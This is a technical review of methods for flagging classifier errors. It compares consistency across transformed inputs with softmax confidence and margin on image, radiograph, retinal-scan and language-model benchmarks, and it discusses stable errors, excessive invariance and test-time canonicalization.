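Kalita and Singh tested whether consistency could add anything to confidence. They fitted a detector to softmax confidence and margin, then added the share of transformed copies that keep the label, which raised AUROC by 0.001. When they also added the change in confidence, AUROC fell to 0.001 below that of the detector using only confidence and margin.

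Making the six changes stronger, which might have disturbed more of the errors, lowered the consistency score's AUROC. Kalita and Singh tried five strengths on the networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC fell from 0.903 at the mildest to 0.755 at the strongest. Other ways of measuring the change in confidence helped a little, but none came within 0.04 of softmax confidence on the frozen convolutional networks.

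#### Errors made with high confidence

Kalita and Singh looked separately at predictions with a softmax confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 pictures per run with 15 errors among them. On these, the share of copies that keep the label had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance. The combined score reached 0.692 and the plain margin 0.773.

This is probably the most damaging result for the check on ordinary pictures, because the check is meant to catch confident errors. Fifteen errors per run is a small number, and a different set of copies might do better, since the six changes didn't include a mirror image. But the margin found more of these errors without any extra runs than the check did with six.

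#### Pictures with similar margins

Given the flip inequality, stability can add information beyond the margin only if the displacement of the logits differs between right and wrong predictions with the same margin. Kalita and Singh sorted each run's pictures into ten groups by margin. In each group with at least five right and five wrong predictions, they checked whether the logits moved further for the wrong ones.

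Within groups of predictions with similar margins, the displacement's length barely distinguished wrong predictions from correct ones, if at all. The average AUROC was 0.515, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Length doesn't capture the displacement's direction, so the AUROC for actual label flips in the same groups, 0.535, is more informative. Even this small excess over 0.5 may come partly from the margin, because each group spans a range of margins, and the predictions with lower margins both flip more and fail more.

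Because a group needs at least five wrong predictions to qualify, this test mainly covers doubtful predictions. A transformer that gets 98% of STL-10 right makes about 20 errors in 1,000 pictures, so at most four of its ten groups can qualify, most likely those with the smallest margins. The evidence on confident predictions comes from the smaller comparison above.

These networks were all designed between about 2014 and 2022, and most had only their last layer trained for the task. The five groups agree, so it is less likely that one odd design explains the result. We can't infer from this how a large current model would behave.

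### Chest radiographs at three sites

A classifier moved to a new hospital makes a different mix of errors, which is when a warning about individual predictions would be most useful. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on radiographs from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and tested both on radiographs from there, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. They mainly studied heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on, and found that these added almost nothing to confidence. They also measured agreement between each radiograph and its mirror image.

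The networks check each radiograph for up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Each radiograph-finding pair counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per network. A network flags a finding if its probability exceeds a threshold chosen at the first hospital. The margin here is the distance between the probability and that threshold on the logit scale. Agreement is high when the network assigns nearly the same probability to the two views of the radiograph.

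Between 47% and 66% of flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct flags from false alarms.

| Network and site | Margin | Mirror agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.646 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.625 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.661 |
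| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.664 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.676 |

The margin was the best single score in five of the six combinations. The exception was the convolutional network at Stanford, where agreement led by 0.009 on only 480 flags, a gap that chance could easily produce. In Hanoi the same network's agreement score was slightly worse than guessing.

The last column uses weights that Chapagai and colleagues fitted on half of the NIH patients. With those weights, agreement helped slightly at Stanford and hurt slightly in Hanoi. Someone installing the system at a fourth hospital couldn't know in advance whether agreement would help or hurt there.

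Flags make up only about 7% of the decisions. For the rest, where an error is a missed finding, the margin beat agreement in all six combinations. Agreement did much better there than on flags, with an AUROC of about 0.72 for both networks at NIH, but this may be because it tracks confidence. Most unflagged findings have probabilities close to zero, which leaves little room for change between two views. A large gap then mostly shows that the probability wasn't near zero, and the margin shows that too.

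Even the best score, the margin, helped only modestly. Keeping the half of the convolutional network's Hanoi flags that had the largest margins cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%.

Two features of the design weaken the case against agreement. The only transformed copy was a mirror image, and both networks had trained on mirrored radiographs, which tends to remove disagreement. Chapagai and colleagues also computed the margin from the average of the two views, so they tested whether comparing the views adds anything to a score that already averages them.

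### Comparing copies and averaging them

Bahat and Shakhnarovich detected errors better with altered copies of the input than with softmax confidence, while Kalita and Singh mostly got worse results with the copies. These results conflict much less when we separate scores that compare the copies from scores that average them. The 2019 and 2020 rows below come from experiments by Bahat and others, and the 2026 rows come from Kalita and Singh.

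| What the score does with the copies | Data | Year | Softmax confidence | Score with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares probabilities | CIFAR-100 | 2019 | 0.834 | 0.835 |
| Compares probabilities | ImageNet | 2019 | 0.842 | 0.852 |
| Compares labels and confidence | CIFAR-10, fully trained | 2026 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Compares labels | CIFAR-10, mixed group | 2026 | 0.865 | 0.742 |
| Averages | CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 0.930 | 0.941 |
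| Averages | CIFAR-10, fully trained | 2026 | 0.920 | 0.939 |
| Averages | CIFAR-10, mixed group | 2026 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

Averaging beat softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 by 0.011 in 2020 and by 0.019 in 2026, while comparing gained little or did worse. Before running their tests on attacked and foreign pictures, Kalita and Singh wrote down five predictions. One was that no score of this family would beat softmax confidence on undamaged pictures, but the average did.

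For the fully trained networks, they averaged over mirrored and slightly shifted copies but computed the consistency score from the six mild changes, so the choice of copies may explain part of the difference.

In their benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues made a similar comparison without altering the pictures. They ran each network 50 times with dropout. One score was the confidence of the averaged output, and another was the mutual information, which is zero when all the runs agree and grows as they diverge. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 6.7% with the averaged confidence, 7.7% with mutual information, and 7.0% with softmax confidence from a single run. The averaged confidence did better than mutual information on all six ordinary test sets for the convolutional networks, but the two were almost equal for vision transformers.

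#### Why an average can succeed where a comparison fails

Averaging and comparing use the same ingredients. Let $p_0$ be the probability of the predicted class on the original picture and $p_k$ its probability on copy $k$. The average over the original and $K$ copies equals

$$r = p_0 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\bar d, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_0 - p_k)$$

So the average is the original confidence minus a fraction of the mean drop. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a confidence of 0.80 on the original image and 0.60 on each of two transformed copies. The mean drop is 0.20, and subtracting two thirds of it, 0.13, from 0.80 gives an average of 0.67.

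A score that only compares predictions across copies of an input discards the original confidence and usually also the sign of the change. Kalita and Singh combined their scores with the original confidence and saw no improvement, but they didn't restore the sign. One of their variants tracked the probability of the original class, but it also used only the size of the change.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained detectors on all the logits, which kept both the confidence and the sign of the change, and the copies improved these detectors. So it seems likely that the copies carry some extra information about ordinary errors, and that this information lies in the direction of the change. A direct test would be to add the signed drop $\bar d$ to a detector that already has the original logits.

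On ordinary photographs, averaging over transformed copies raises AUROC by roughly 0.01 to 0.02, and sometimes not at all, but it takes several extra runs per picture. Counting label flips isn't worth the extra runs if the classifier's probabilities are available.

### Noisy pictures

Softmax confidence is a worse guide on damaged pictures. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on a public set of pictures with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. Over the whole set, the consistency score was again slightly behind softmax confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835.

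The results behind the total varied with the kind of damage. The consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but it was about 0.04 worse on blurred pictures and about level or behind on simulated weather and digital damage.

The networks were also most overconfident under noise, where their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Across the 19 kinds of damage, adding consistency to confidence helped more when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

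Most of the improvement on noisy pictures came from one of the six changes, the slight blur, which removes some of the noise. A score computed from the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878 on these pictures, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

#### Why the gain failed to carry over

A developer who uses both confidence and consistency must decide how much weight to give each. Kalita and Singh fitted the weights on labelled pictures of various kinds, then measured how much the consistency features improved error detection on noisy pictures.

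| Labelled pictures used to fit the weights | Change in AUROC on noisy pictures |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise included | +0.067 |
| Every other family of damage, but no noise | +0.002 |
| Undamaged pictures only | +0.009 |

The gain nearly disappeared when the fitting data didn't include noise. When the fitting data left out blur, adding the consistency features lowered AUROC on blurred pictures by 0.046.

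We'd expect this if stability means different things in different conditions. On undamaged pictures, stability should get almost no weight relative to the margin, so a detector fitted on them gives it almost none, even when it is later used on noisy pictures. The combination fitted at NIH had the same problem in Hanoi, but to a lesser degree.

Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency features help only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled, which seems slightly too strong. The consistency score beat the margin on noisy pictures without using labelled ones, which were needed only to find the right mixture. A developer who knows that a camera has become noisy could switch to the blurred-copy score without labelling anything. But the developer would have to know that noise is the problem, because switching scores when the pictures are blurred would make the ranking worse.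 Kalita and Singh also singled out the blurred copy after seeing which change worked best. A detector that estimates the amount of noise before selecting a score would be worth trying.

The check had no such advantage on pictures of unfamiliar things. When the CIFAR-10 networks received house numbers mixed with ordinary test pictures, softmax confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.890 and the consistency score with 0.841. For CIFAR-100 pictures, which look more like the training data, the figures were 0.853 and 0.844. But a score computed only from the copy with faint added noise reached 0.910 on the house numbers and beat softmax confidence in 39 of 42 runs. Nobody had predicted this result, so it needs repeating on other unfamiliar pictures before anyone relies on it.

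### Stable networks are more accurate, which is a different matter

A much more favourable result for stability concerns whole networks. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, took 150 ImageNet classifiers, from old convolutional designs to transformers pretrained on huge collections, and measured how invariant each one was. They rotated every picture by 90°, 180° and 270°, and in a second test removed its colour. If the label changed, the picture scored zero. If it stayed, the score was the geometric mean of the two confidences:

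$$\text{EI} = \sqrt{p\,p'}$$

Here $p$ is the softmax confidence on the original and $p'$ is the largest probability on the copy. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same class give a score of 0.6. Each network's average score over a test set closely tracked its accuracy. For rotations, the correlation was above 0.9 on most of the test sets, including sketches, artistic renderings and a re-collected version of ImageNet. For greyscale, it was above 0.84.

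We can't conclude that a stable prediction is more likely to be right, because both quantities are averages over thousands of pictures. Two invented networks, each tested on 1,000 pictures, can illustrate this.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Share of predictions that stay stable | 90% | 70% |
| Right predictions that stay stable | 810 of 900 | 490 of 700 |
| Wrong predictions that stay stable | 90 of 100 | 210 of 300 |

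The more stable network is also the more accurate one, and a hundred more networks following this pattern would show a perfect correlation between stability and accuracy. Within each network, however, stability is useless for finding errors, because right and wrong predictions are stable equally often, 90% of the time in A and 70% in B.

A common cause, such as more training data, can produce such a pattern. Deng and colleagues found that networks trained on more data tended to be both more accurate and more invariant. A network trained on more objects at odd angles will keep more of its labels, including some incorrect ones, when images are rotated.

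Across Kalita and Singh's 16 pairings of a frozen convolutional network with a dataset, mean consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.59. But in every pairing, consistency was worse than softmax confidence at finding the network's errors.

The score that Deng and colleagues used also includes confidence, so its correlation with accuracy isn't evidence about label stability alone. When they counted only whether the label stayed the same, the correlation was still clear on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but on the harder sets it was weaker than with the full score. Average confidence alone also correlated less well than the full score. Confidence and stability together therefore ranked whole networks better than either one did alone, a stronger result than Kalita and Singh found for single predictions.

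Measures of this kind need no labels, so a developer could use them to choose among several networks for a new collection of pictures, or to estimate how well one network performs on it. Deng and colleagues found that a single network's invariance also rose and fell with its accuracy across many kinds of damaged pictures, with correlations above 0.9.

One established method of estimating a classifier's accuracy sets a confidence threshold using labelled pictures, then takes the share of new predictions above that threshold as the estimate. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, Kalita and Singh found that these estimates differed from the true accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on average with softmax confidence, and by 12.4 when they used the consistency score instead.

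## Errors that no transformation disturbs

A stable error is a wrong prediction that stays the same on every altered copy of the input. It gets the best possible score on a consistency check, so a user who relies on the check alone will accept it.

How many errors are stable depends on how the copies are made. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written class names, on 64 random crops of each picture, some of them mirrored. In 27% to 51% of the cases where the averaged prediction was wrong, all 64 crops got a wrong label. The wrong labels may have differed between crops, so these figures are an upper limit on the share of stable errors in this test. But some crops showed as little as 8% of the picture, and the milder copies in a typical check would probably leave more errors undisturbed.

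### A misleading cue that every copy shares

Suppose nearly every boat in the training pictures is on water, and the classifier relies on the water. It then labels a car in a flooded street "boat". Mirroring the picture, brightening it or cropping a little of it leaves the water in view, so the label stays the same.

Texture can mislead a classifier in the same way. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier findings that networks rely heavily on statistics that are similar across a picture, and less on shape. Flipping or shifting the picture hardly changes these statistics, so a label based on them usually stays the same.

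A transformation that removes the cue could expose the error. If the developer replaced the water with grass, the flooded car's label might change from "boat" to "car". But the labels of many real boats would probably change too, because the classifier relied on the water to identify them, and those changes would be false alarms. The developer would also have to suspect the water first. Once they do, adding boats on trailers and cars in floods to the training data seems a better use of effort.

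### Ignoring the feature that matters

A classifier can also ignore features that determine the correct label, so its output stays the same when an image changes enough to alter that label. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

To demonstrate it, they built a network that can run backwards. For each picture it computes 1,000 logits, $z_s$, and a long list of other numbers, $z_n$, which together determine the picture exactly. They took the logits from one photograph and the other numbers from a second, and ran the network $F$ in reverse:

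$$x_{new} = F^{-1}\left(z_s^{(1)},\, z_n^{(2)}\right)$$

The new picture looks much like the second photograph but has exactly the same logits as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was ordinary for the time, at 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues got nearly the same result with ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards, by adjusting one picture until its logits matched another's.

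A network with perfect test accuracy can still have this problem. In a toy task, a network had to classify points in a 100-dimensional space as lying at distance 1 or distance 10 from the centre. It got every test point right, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They blame the usual training objective, which rewards a high probability for the right class. Once a few features achieve that on the training data, using the rest does not improve the objective.

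The constructed picture has the same softmax confidence and margin as the photograph that supplied its logits. A consistency check might tell them apart, because two pictures with equal logits can have different logits after both are mirrored. Jacobsen and colleagues didn't test this.

The check fails completely if the network ignores the distinguishing feature in the transformed copies as well as in the original. Suppose an edible mushroom and a poisonous one differ only in a ring around the stem, and the classifier ignores the ring. Two pictures that match in everything but the ring then get the same logits, and so do their mirror images, crops and brighter copies. No detector that works from those logits can tell the two mushrooms apart.

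Later work found such invariances in many networks. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Feather and colleagues took more than a dozen vision networks in 2023 and constructed pictures that produced activity matching a real picture's at a chosen layer. For deep layers, the pictures looked like noise, and people asked to classify them did little better than chance. Adversarial training made the pictures more recognisable than any other remedy, but still not fully recognisable.

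### Wrong class frequencies

A classifier learns how common each class is, and this can produce stable errors when the frequencies change. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier's logit for class $c$ is

$$z_c(x) = \ln p(x \mid c) + \ln \pi_c + \text{constant}$$

where $p(x \mid c)$ measures how well the picture fits the class, $\pi_c$ is the class's frequency in training, and the constant is the same for every class. The term $\ln \pi_c$ doesn't depend on the picture, so every altered copy receives the same push toward the common classes. It also cancels out of the logit displacement.

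The retinal scans in Kalita and Singh's comparison are a real example. In the training data, 47.2% of the scans are normal and 8.0% show drusen, small deposits under the retina. The test set has equal numbers of all four classes. The training frequencies add $\ln(47.2/8.0) = 1.77$ to the log-odds of "normal" over "drusen". Suppose a test scan's appearance favours drusen by 0.7 in log-odds. An ideal classifier trained on these frequencies still predicts "normal", with a margin of about 1.1, and a slight blur that moves the logits by a few tenths won't change the prediction.

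One of the networks, a ResNet-18 with only its last layer trained on the scans, classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly but recognised only 12% of those with drusen. On average, its label stayed the same on 91.3% of a scan's copies. Even if every label change had occurred on a misclassified scan, those scans would still have kept their label on about 72% of their copies, not counting the rotation that left the scan unchanged.

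Kalita and Singh considered another explanation, that features learned from everyday photographs are poorly suited to retinal scans. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on the scans alone. It reached 75.3% accuracy and kept 95.3% of its labels when the scans were transformed, so the mismatch can't be the whole cause.

They then corrected the logits for the change in frequencies:

$$z_c' = z_c + \ln \pi_c^{test} - \ln \pi_c^{train}$$

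For the scan in the example, the correction removes the head start and leaves drusen ahead by 0.7. Over 33 runs with various networks and training methods, it raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. The average gap between accuracy and mean consistency shrank by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. A negative gap means only that errors are more common than instability, so the increase in correct drusen labels is more informative.

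The correction used the true test frequencies, which a clinic may not know. When Kalita and Singh estimated them from the unlabelled scans, the gap shrank only to −0.224. Part of the gap also has a cause other than the change in frequencies. Networks in which only the last layer was trained still had gaps of about −0.10 to −0.13 on scans with the training frequencies, and these remain unexplained.

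A second experiment shows that skewed class frequencies in the training data can create stable errors where there were few before. Kalita and Singh removed most of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and tested the network on equal numbers of every class.

| Birds and cats kept in training | Birds and cats recognised | Copies of them that keep the label | Gap | Gap after correction |
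|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 87% | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 48% | 81% | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 9% | 82% | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the pictures kept, the network mislabeled 91% of the birds and cats, but its labels for them were almost as stable as before.

### Classifiers that cannot fail the check

Developers sometimes build a symmetry into a network so that it never has to learn it. If its logits are exactly invariant under a group of transformations, such as the quarter turns, every copy has the original's logits. The share of copies that keep the label is always 1, the mean change in confidence is always 0, and averaging returns the original output. Write $T$ for the event that a prediction passes the check. Since every prediction passes, Bayes' rule gives

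$$P(\text{wrong} \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(T)} = \frac{1 \times P(\text{wrong})}{1} = P(\text{wrong})$$

A user who runs the check learns nothing about whether the prediction is right. Every right prediction gets the same score as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. This holds even if the symmetry suits the task perfectly and the classifier is very accurate.

If the symmetry doesn't suit the task, the design itself forces errors, and all of them pass. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, restate a theorem by Wang and colleagues (2024) about this. An invariant classifier must give one label to a whole orbit, the set of pictures that the group can turn into one another. At best it picks the orbit's most common true label, and it is wrong on the rest. With a finite number of orbits $O$, the error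 rate is therefore at least

$$\sum_{O} \min_{c}\, P(x \in O \text{ and the true label is not } c)$$

Suppose a digit classifier is exactly invariant under half turns, and every 6 in the data becomes one of the 9s when turned. If 6s and 9s each make up 10% of the digits, the classifier must get at least 10% of all digits wrong. If 12% are 6s and 8% are 9s, it can label them all 6 and get 8% of all digits wrong. In both cases, the classifier would appear perfectly stable in a half-turn check. Berman and colleagues extend the bound to calibration and find that a mismatched symmetry can also make confidence match accuracy less well, so confidence may be less help here.

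The remedy is to test with transformations to which the system is not invariant, but developers may not know which invariances it has. For example, if a program rescales every picture to the same average brightness before classifying it, a brightness test is nearly useless, whichever network does the classifying.

### The same wrong answer to every wording

Language models make stable errors too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, took 200 questions from each of four finance question sets, three of them multiple-choice exams and one requiring free-form calculations. They applied up to ten types of alteration, including rewording the question, reordering the options, adding irrelevant text and translating, and made three variants of each type. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants.

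For multiple choice, the consistency score is $1 - H/\ln n$, where $H$ is the entropy of the $n$ answers. Here there are four answers, one for the original and one for each of three variants. The score is 1 if all four agree and 0 if all four differ. The table divides the 23,170 observations at a score of 0.8.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
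| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, but 60% of the errors were consistent answers. These errors made up 5.24% of all observations. Accepting only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Zhang and colleagues report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to all three variants, which they take as evidence of a fixed preference for that answer. The percentage probably reflects the question format more than such a preference. If one of four multiple-choice answers differs, the score drops to 0.59, so a score of 0.8 already requires all four to agree. The 77.7% comes to 942 cases, which is the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice exams, and the other 271 match the number on the free-form set. The same arithmetic largely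 explains why raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 1 hardly changed the results. Still, 942 identical wrong answers are a substantial number, and no check based on agreement could have caught them.

One of the ten alterations, negating the question, reverses the right answer. If a model still gives the same answer, a check that expects a change will detect the error. Only 42 of the 1,213 cases were of this kind.

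### Repeated sampling

A user can also ask a language model the same question several times. The answers can differ because the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same thing.

Repeated sampling measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are for one fixed input, so it is closer to softmax confidence than to a consistency check. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, raising the first answer's probability to 0.988. The chance that all 15 samples give that answer is $0.988^{15}$, or about 83%. Such agreement follows from the original 0.9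 and adds no evidence about how the model would respond to a different wording.

Changing the input can change some wrong answers that stay the same under repeated sampling. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 samples per question from older OpenAI models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below the model's overall error rate of 52%. Ding then put the options in two other orders for 48 of the questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all the orders for only 56% of these questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's did for 35%.

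Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

Other detectors were also worse at catching self-consistent errors. When all the errors were of this kind, the answer's probability had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63 for four models on science and trivia questions. A measure of disagreement among samples scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Low scores are close to guaranteed for this measure, because self-consistent errors are defined as those on which the samples don't disagree.

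### Signals other than agreement

#### From inside the network

The layers before the logits contain information that the logits may leave out. Tan and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict errors from a model's internal activity. When trained and tested on the same kind of question, the probe detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 and inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96.

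For image classifiers, Shin and Kim built a detector that needs no extra training of the network. It takes the features from the layer just before the logits and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most, because softmax confidence already reflects most of what those directions say about the class. It then measures how far the remainder lies from that of correctly classified training pictures in the predicted class. This distance becomes a score $s_r$, the share of correctly classified validation pictures that lie further out. Softmax confidence becomes a similar score $s_m$, and the detector combines them as

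$$w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

with a weight $w$ tuned on ordinary labelled pictures.

Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on 77 sets of damaged or unusual pictures. The combination matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 cases, measured by excess risk averaged over all levels of coverage. It was reliable, but the gains were small. Mean AUROC rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for the network with the weakest softmax ranking in their main comparison, and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for a vision transformer. The detector also misses errors whose features look typical of the wrong class. It would miss the poisonous mushroom, because a network that ignores the ring gives it the features of an edible one.

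Internal signals can look more useful than they are when a study doesn't compare them with everything already available. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined the question, the answer's text, its probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples into one detector. Adding internal activity from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters raised AUROC by 0.004 on a task that required recalling identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The recall task left little room for improvement, because for another model the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983. Li and colleagues didn't report self-consistent errors separately, and internal activity may help most with those.

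#### From a second model

A second model helps if its invariances differ from the first model's. For pictures, some evidence suggests that invariances are largely specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that pictures constructed to match other pictures in one network's deep layers are hard for other networks to recognise, as they are for people.

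Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B made the same self-consistent errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made them. They fed one model's answers to another, trained a probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined the new probe's score with the original probe's. This raised AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

Part of the gain may come from using a stronger model. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe scored 0.825 and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 by itself. Combining them added only another 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination did not use the original model at all. A user with access to the larger model might do better to ask it the question directly. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, whose own probe scored 0.813, raised the combined score to 0.845, so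 a different kind of model can help without being stronger.

The 2026 studies are less encouraging about comparing two models' answers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, when independent errors would have produced about 45. Hard questions alone could explain some of that excess. Ding looked at which wrong option the models chose. On the 14 science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed, they picked the same wrong option 10 times (71%), compared with an expected 38%. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since on at least one question every model gave the same answer and the key listed a different one.

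#### From records of the transformation

The transformation applied to each copy is known, and Sukumar and Thayasiyam used this information to choose which of CLIP's crops to average. The usual method keeps the crops with the lowest entropy, which have the most confident predictions. But a crop of bare background can also get a very confident label. Among wrong predictions for which at least one crop was right, entropy ranked right crops above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.503, about chance.

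Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked the crops partly by how much of the picture each contained. Accuracy rose on 14 of 15 datasets, by 0.98 percentage points on average, and seven of the gains were statistically significant. They don't know why the ranking works, and crop area alone ranked the crops hardly better than entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.510. They also tuned two settings for their own method and none for the usual one, which may account for part of the gain.

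This method improves the label and doesn't flag errors, but a consistency check could use the same records. A label flip on a crop that contains 90% of the picture is probably stronger evidence of an error than a flip on one that contains 8%. Weighting flips by crop size could reduce false alarms, but it can't reveal an error when every crop gets the same wrong label.

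## Undoing a rotation or rescaling before classifying

A consistency check can miss an error because every copy shares the original's unusual pose. Many cameras store a portrait photo sideways, with a tag that tells viewing software how to turn it. *Which Way Is Up?* (Shi and Gong, 2026) examined five networks that reconstruct 3D scenes from photos and found that the official software for four of them ignores the tag. A classifier with the same fault would receive a sideways picture, and slightly cropped or brightened copies would be sideways too. They might all get the same wrong label, even though a quarter turn would produce the right one.

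Canonicalization searches for the rotation or rescaling that makes a picture most resemble the training data, then classifies the transformed picture without changing the classifier. The checks described so far instead transform the original picture to test whether the predicted label stays the same.

### The search

A developer first chooses a family of transformations $G$, such as all rotations, and a score $S$ that is high for unfamiliar-looking pictures. For each input $x$, the program generates candidates from the family, scores them, and keeps the one with the lowest score:

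$$h(x) = g^*(x), \qquad g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} S(g(x))$$

The classifier then labels $h(x)$, the canonical form of the picture. If the family is a group, a picture and its rotated copy have the same orbit, so an exact search with a unique minimum finds the same canonical form for both. No transformation in the family then changes the final label, though the label can still be wrong.

Suppose a classifier receives a sideways photo of a cat. The table shows invented logits for four candidates. The last column gives the energy, $-\ln \sum_c e^{z_c}$, which is low when at least one logit is high.

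| Turn applied | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Label | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 3.0, 1.0 | dog | −3.41 |
| 90° | 6.0, 2.0, 1.0 | cat | −6.02 |
| 180° | 2.5, 2.8, 1.0 | dog | −3.45 |
| 270° | 3.5, 3.0, 1.0 | cat | −4.02 |

The 90° turn has the lowest energy, so the program classifies that version and returns "cat". With four candidates, it can try them all. If the picture may also have been stretched and slanted by any amount, the program has to sample candidates instead.

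### Scoring how familiar a version looks

The simplest scores, such as softmax confidence and energy, use only the logits and need no stored data. They rely on the classifier being less confident on unusual poses, which isn't always true.

To compute a nearest-neighbour score, the developer runs the classifier on training pictures and stores its internal features for each one. A candidate's score is the average distance from its features to the few closest stored ones. A per-class version compares the candidate only with training pictures of the class the classifier assigned to it.

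The score can also come from large models trained on huge collections of pictures. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FoCAL, which adds two scores together. The first comes from CLIP and is low when the picture strongly matches one of the class names. The second comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise. FoCAL adds noise to the candidate picture and measures the generator's error in predicting that noise, which tends to be smaller for ordinary-looking pictures. In one test of rotated pictures, CLIP alone picked the correct rotation 68.9% of the time, the generator alone 82.7%, and the sum 89.5%.

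### Twenty scores and nine searches

Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. They noticed that any of the many existing scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs could guide the search. They tested about twenty of these scores and nine search methods on handwritten characters, sketches and 3D objects. Scores based on distances between features did best on every dataset, although the top score varied from one dataset to another.

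They also tested a ResNet-50 on objects cut out of ImageNet photographs and pasted at random angles onto new backgrounds. The program tried 17 evenly spaced rotations of each picture.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 48.0% |
| Average over 16 rotations | 54.9% |
| Canonicalization, logit energy | 48.3% |
| Canonicalization, per-class nearest neighbours | 60.7% |

The search gained 0.3 points with the energy of the logits and 12.7 with nearest neighbours, where it beat averaging by 5.8 points. Averaging probably did worse because most of its 16 rotations are far from upright, so it combines a few good views with many bad ones.

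The nearest-neighbour score benefited from settings that Lindner and colleagues tuned on rotated ImageNet pictures with known labels, and from a coarse record they kept of where in the picture each feature occurred. When they averaged out this positional information, accuracy fell to 57.8%, which makes sense if pose depends mostly on where the features are.

A score that detects unfamiliar pictures well may not work well for this search, because detection compares different pictures while canonicalization compares versions of one picture. Lindner and colleagues found that, on handwritten characters, the best settings for detection weren't the best for canonicalization.

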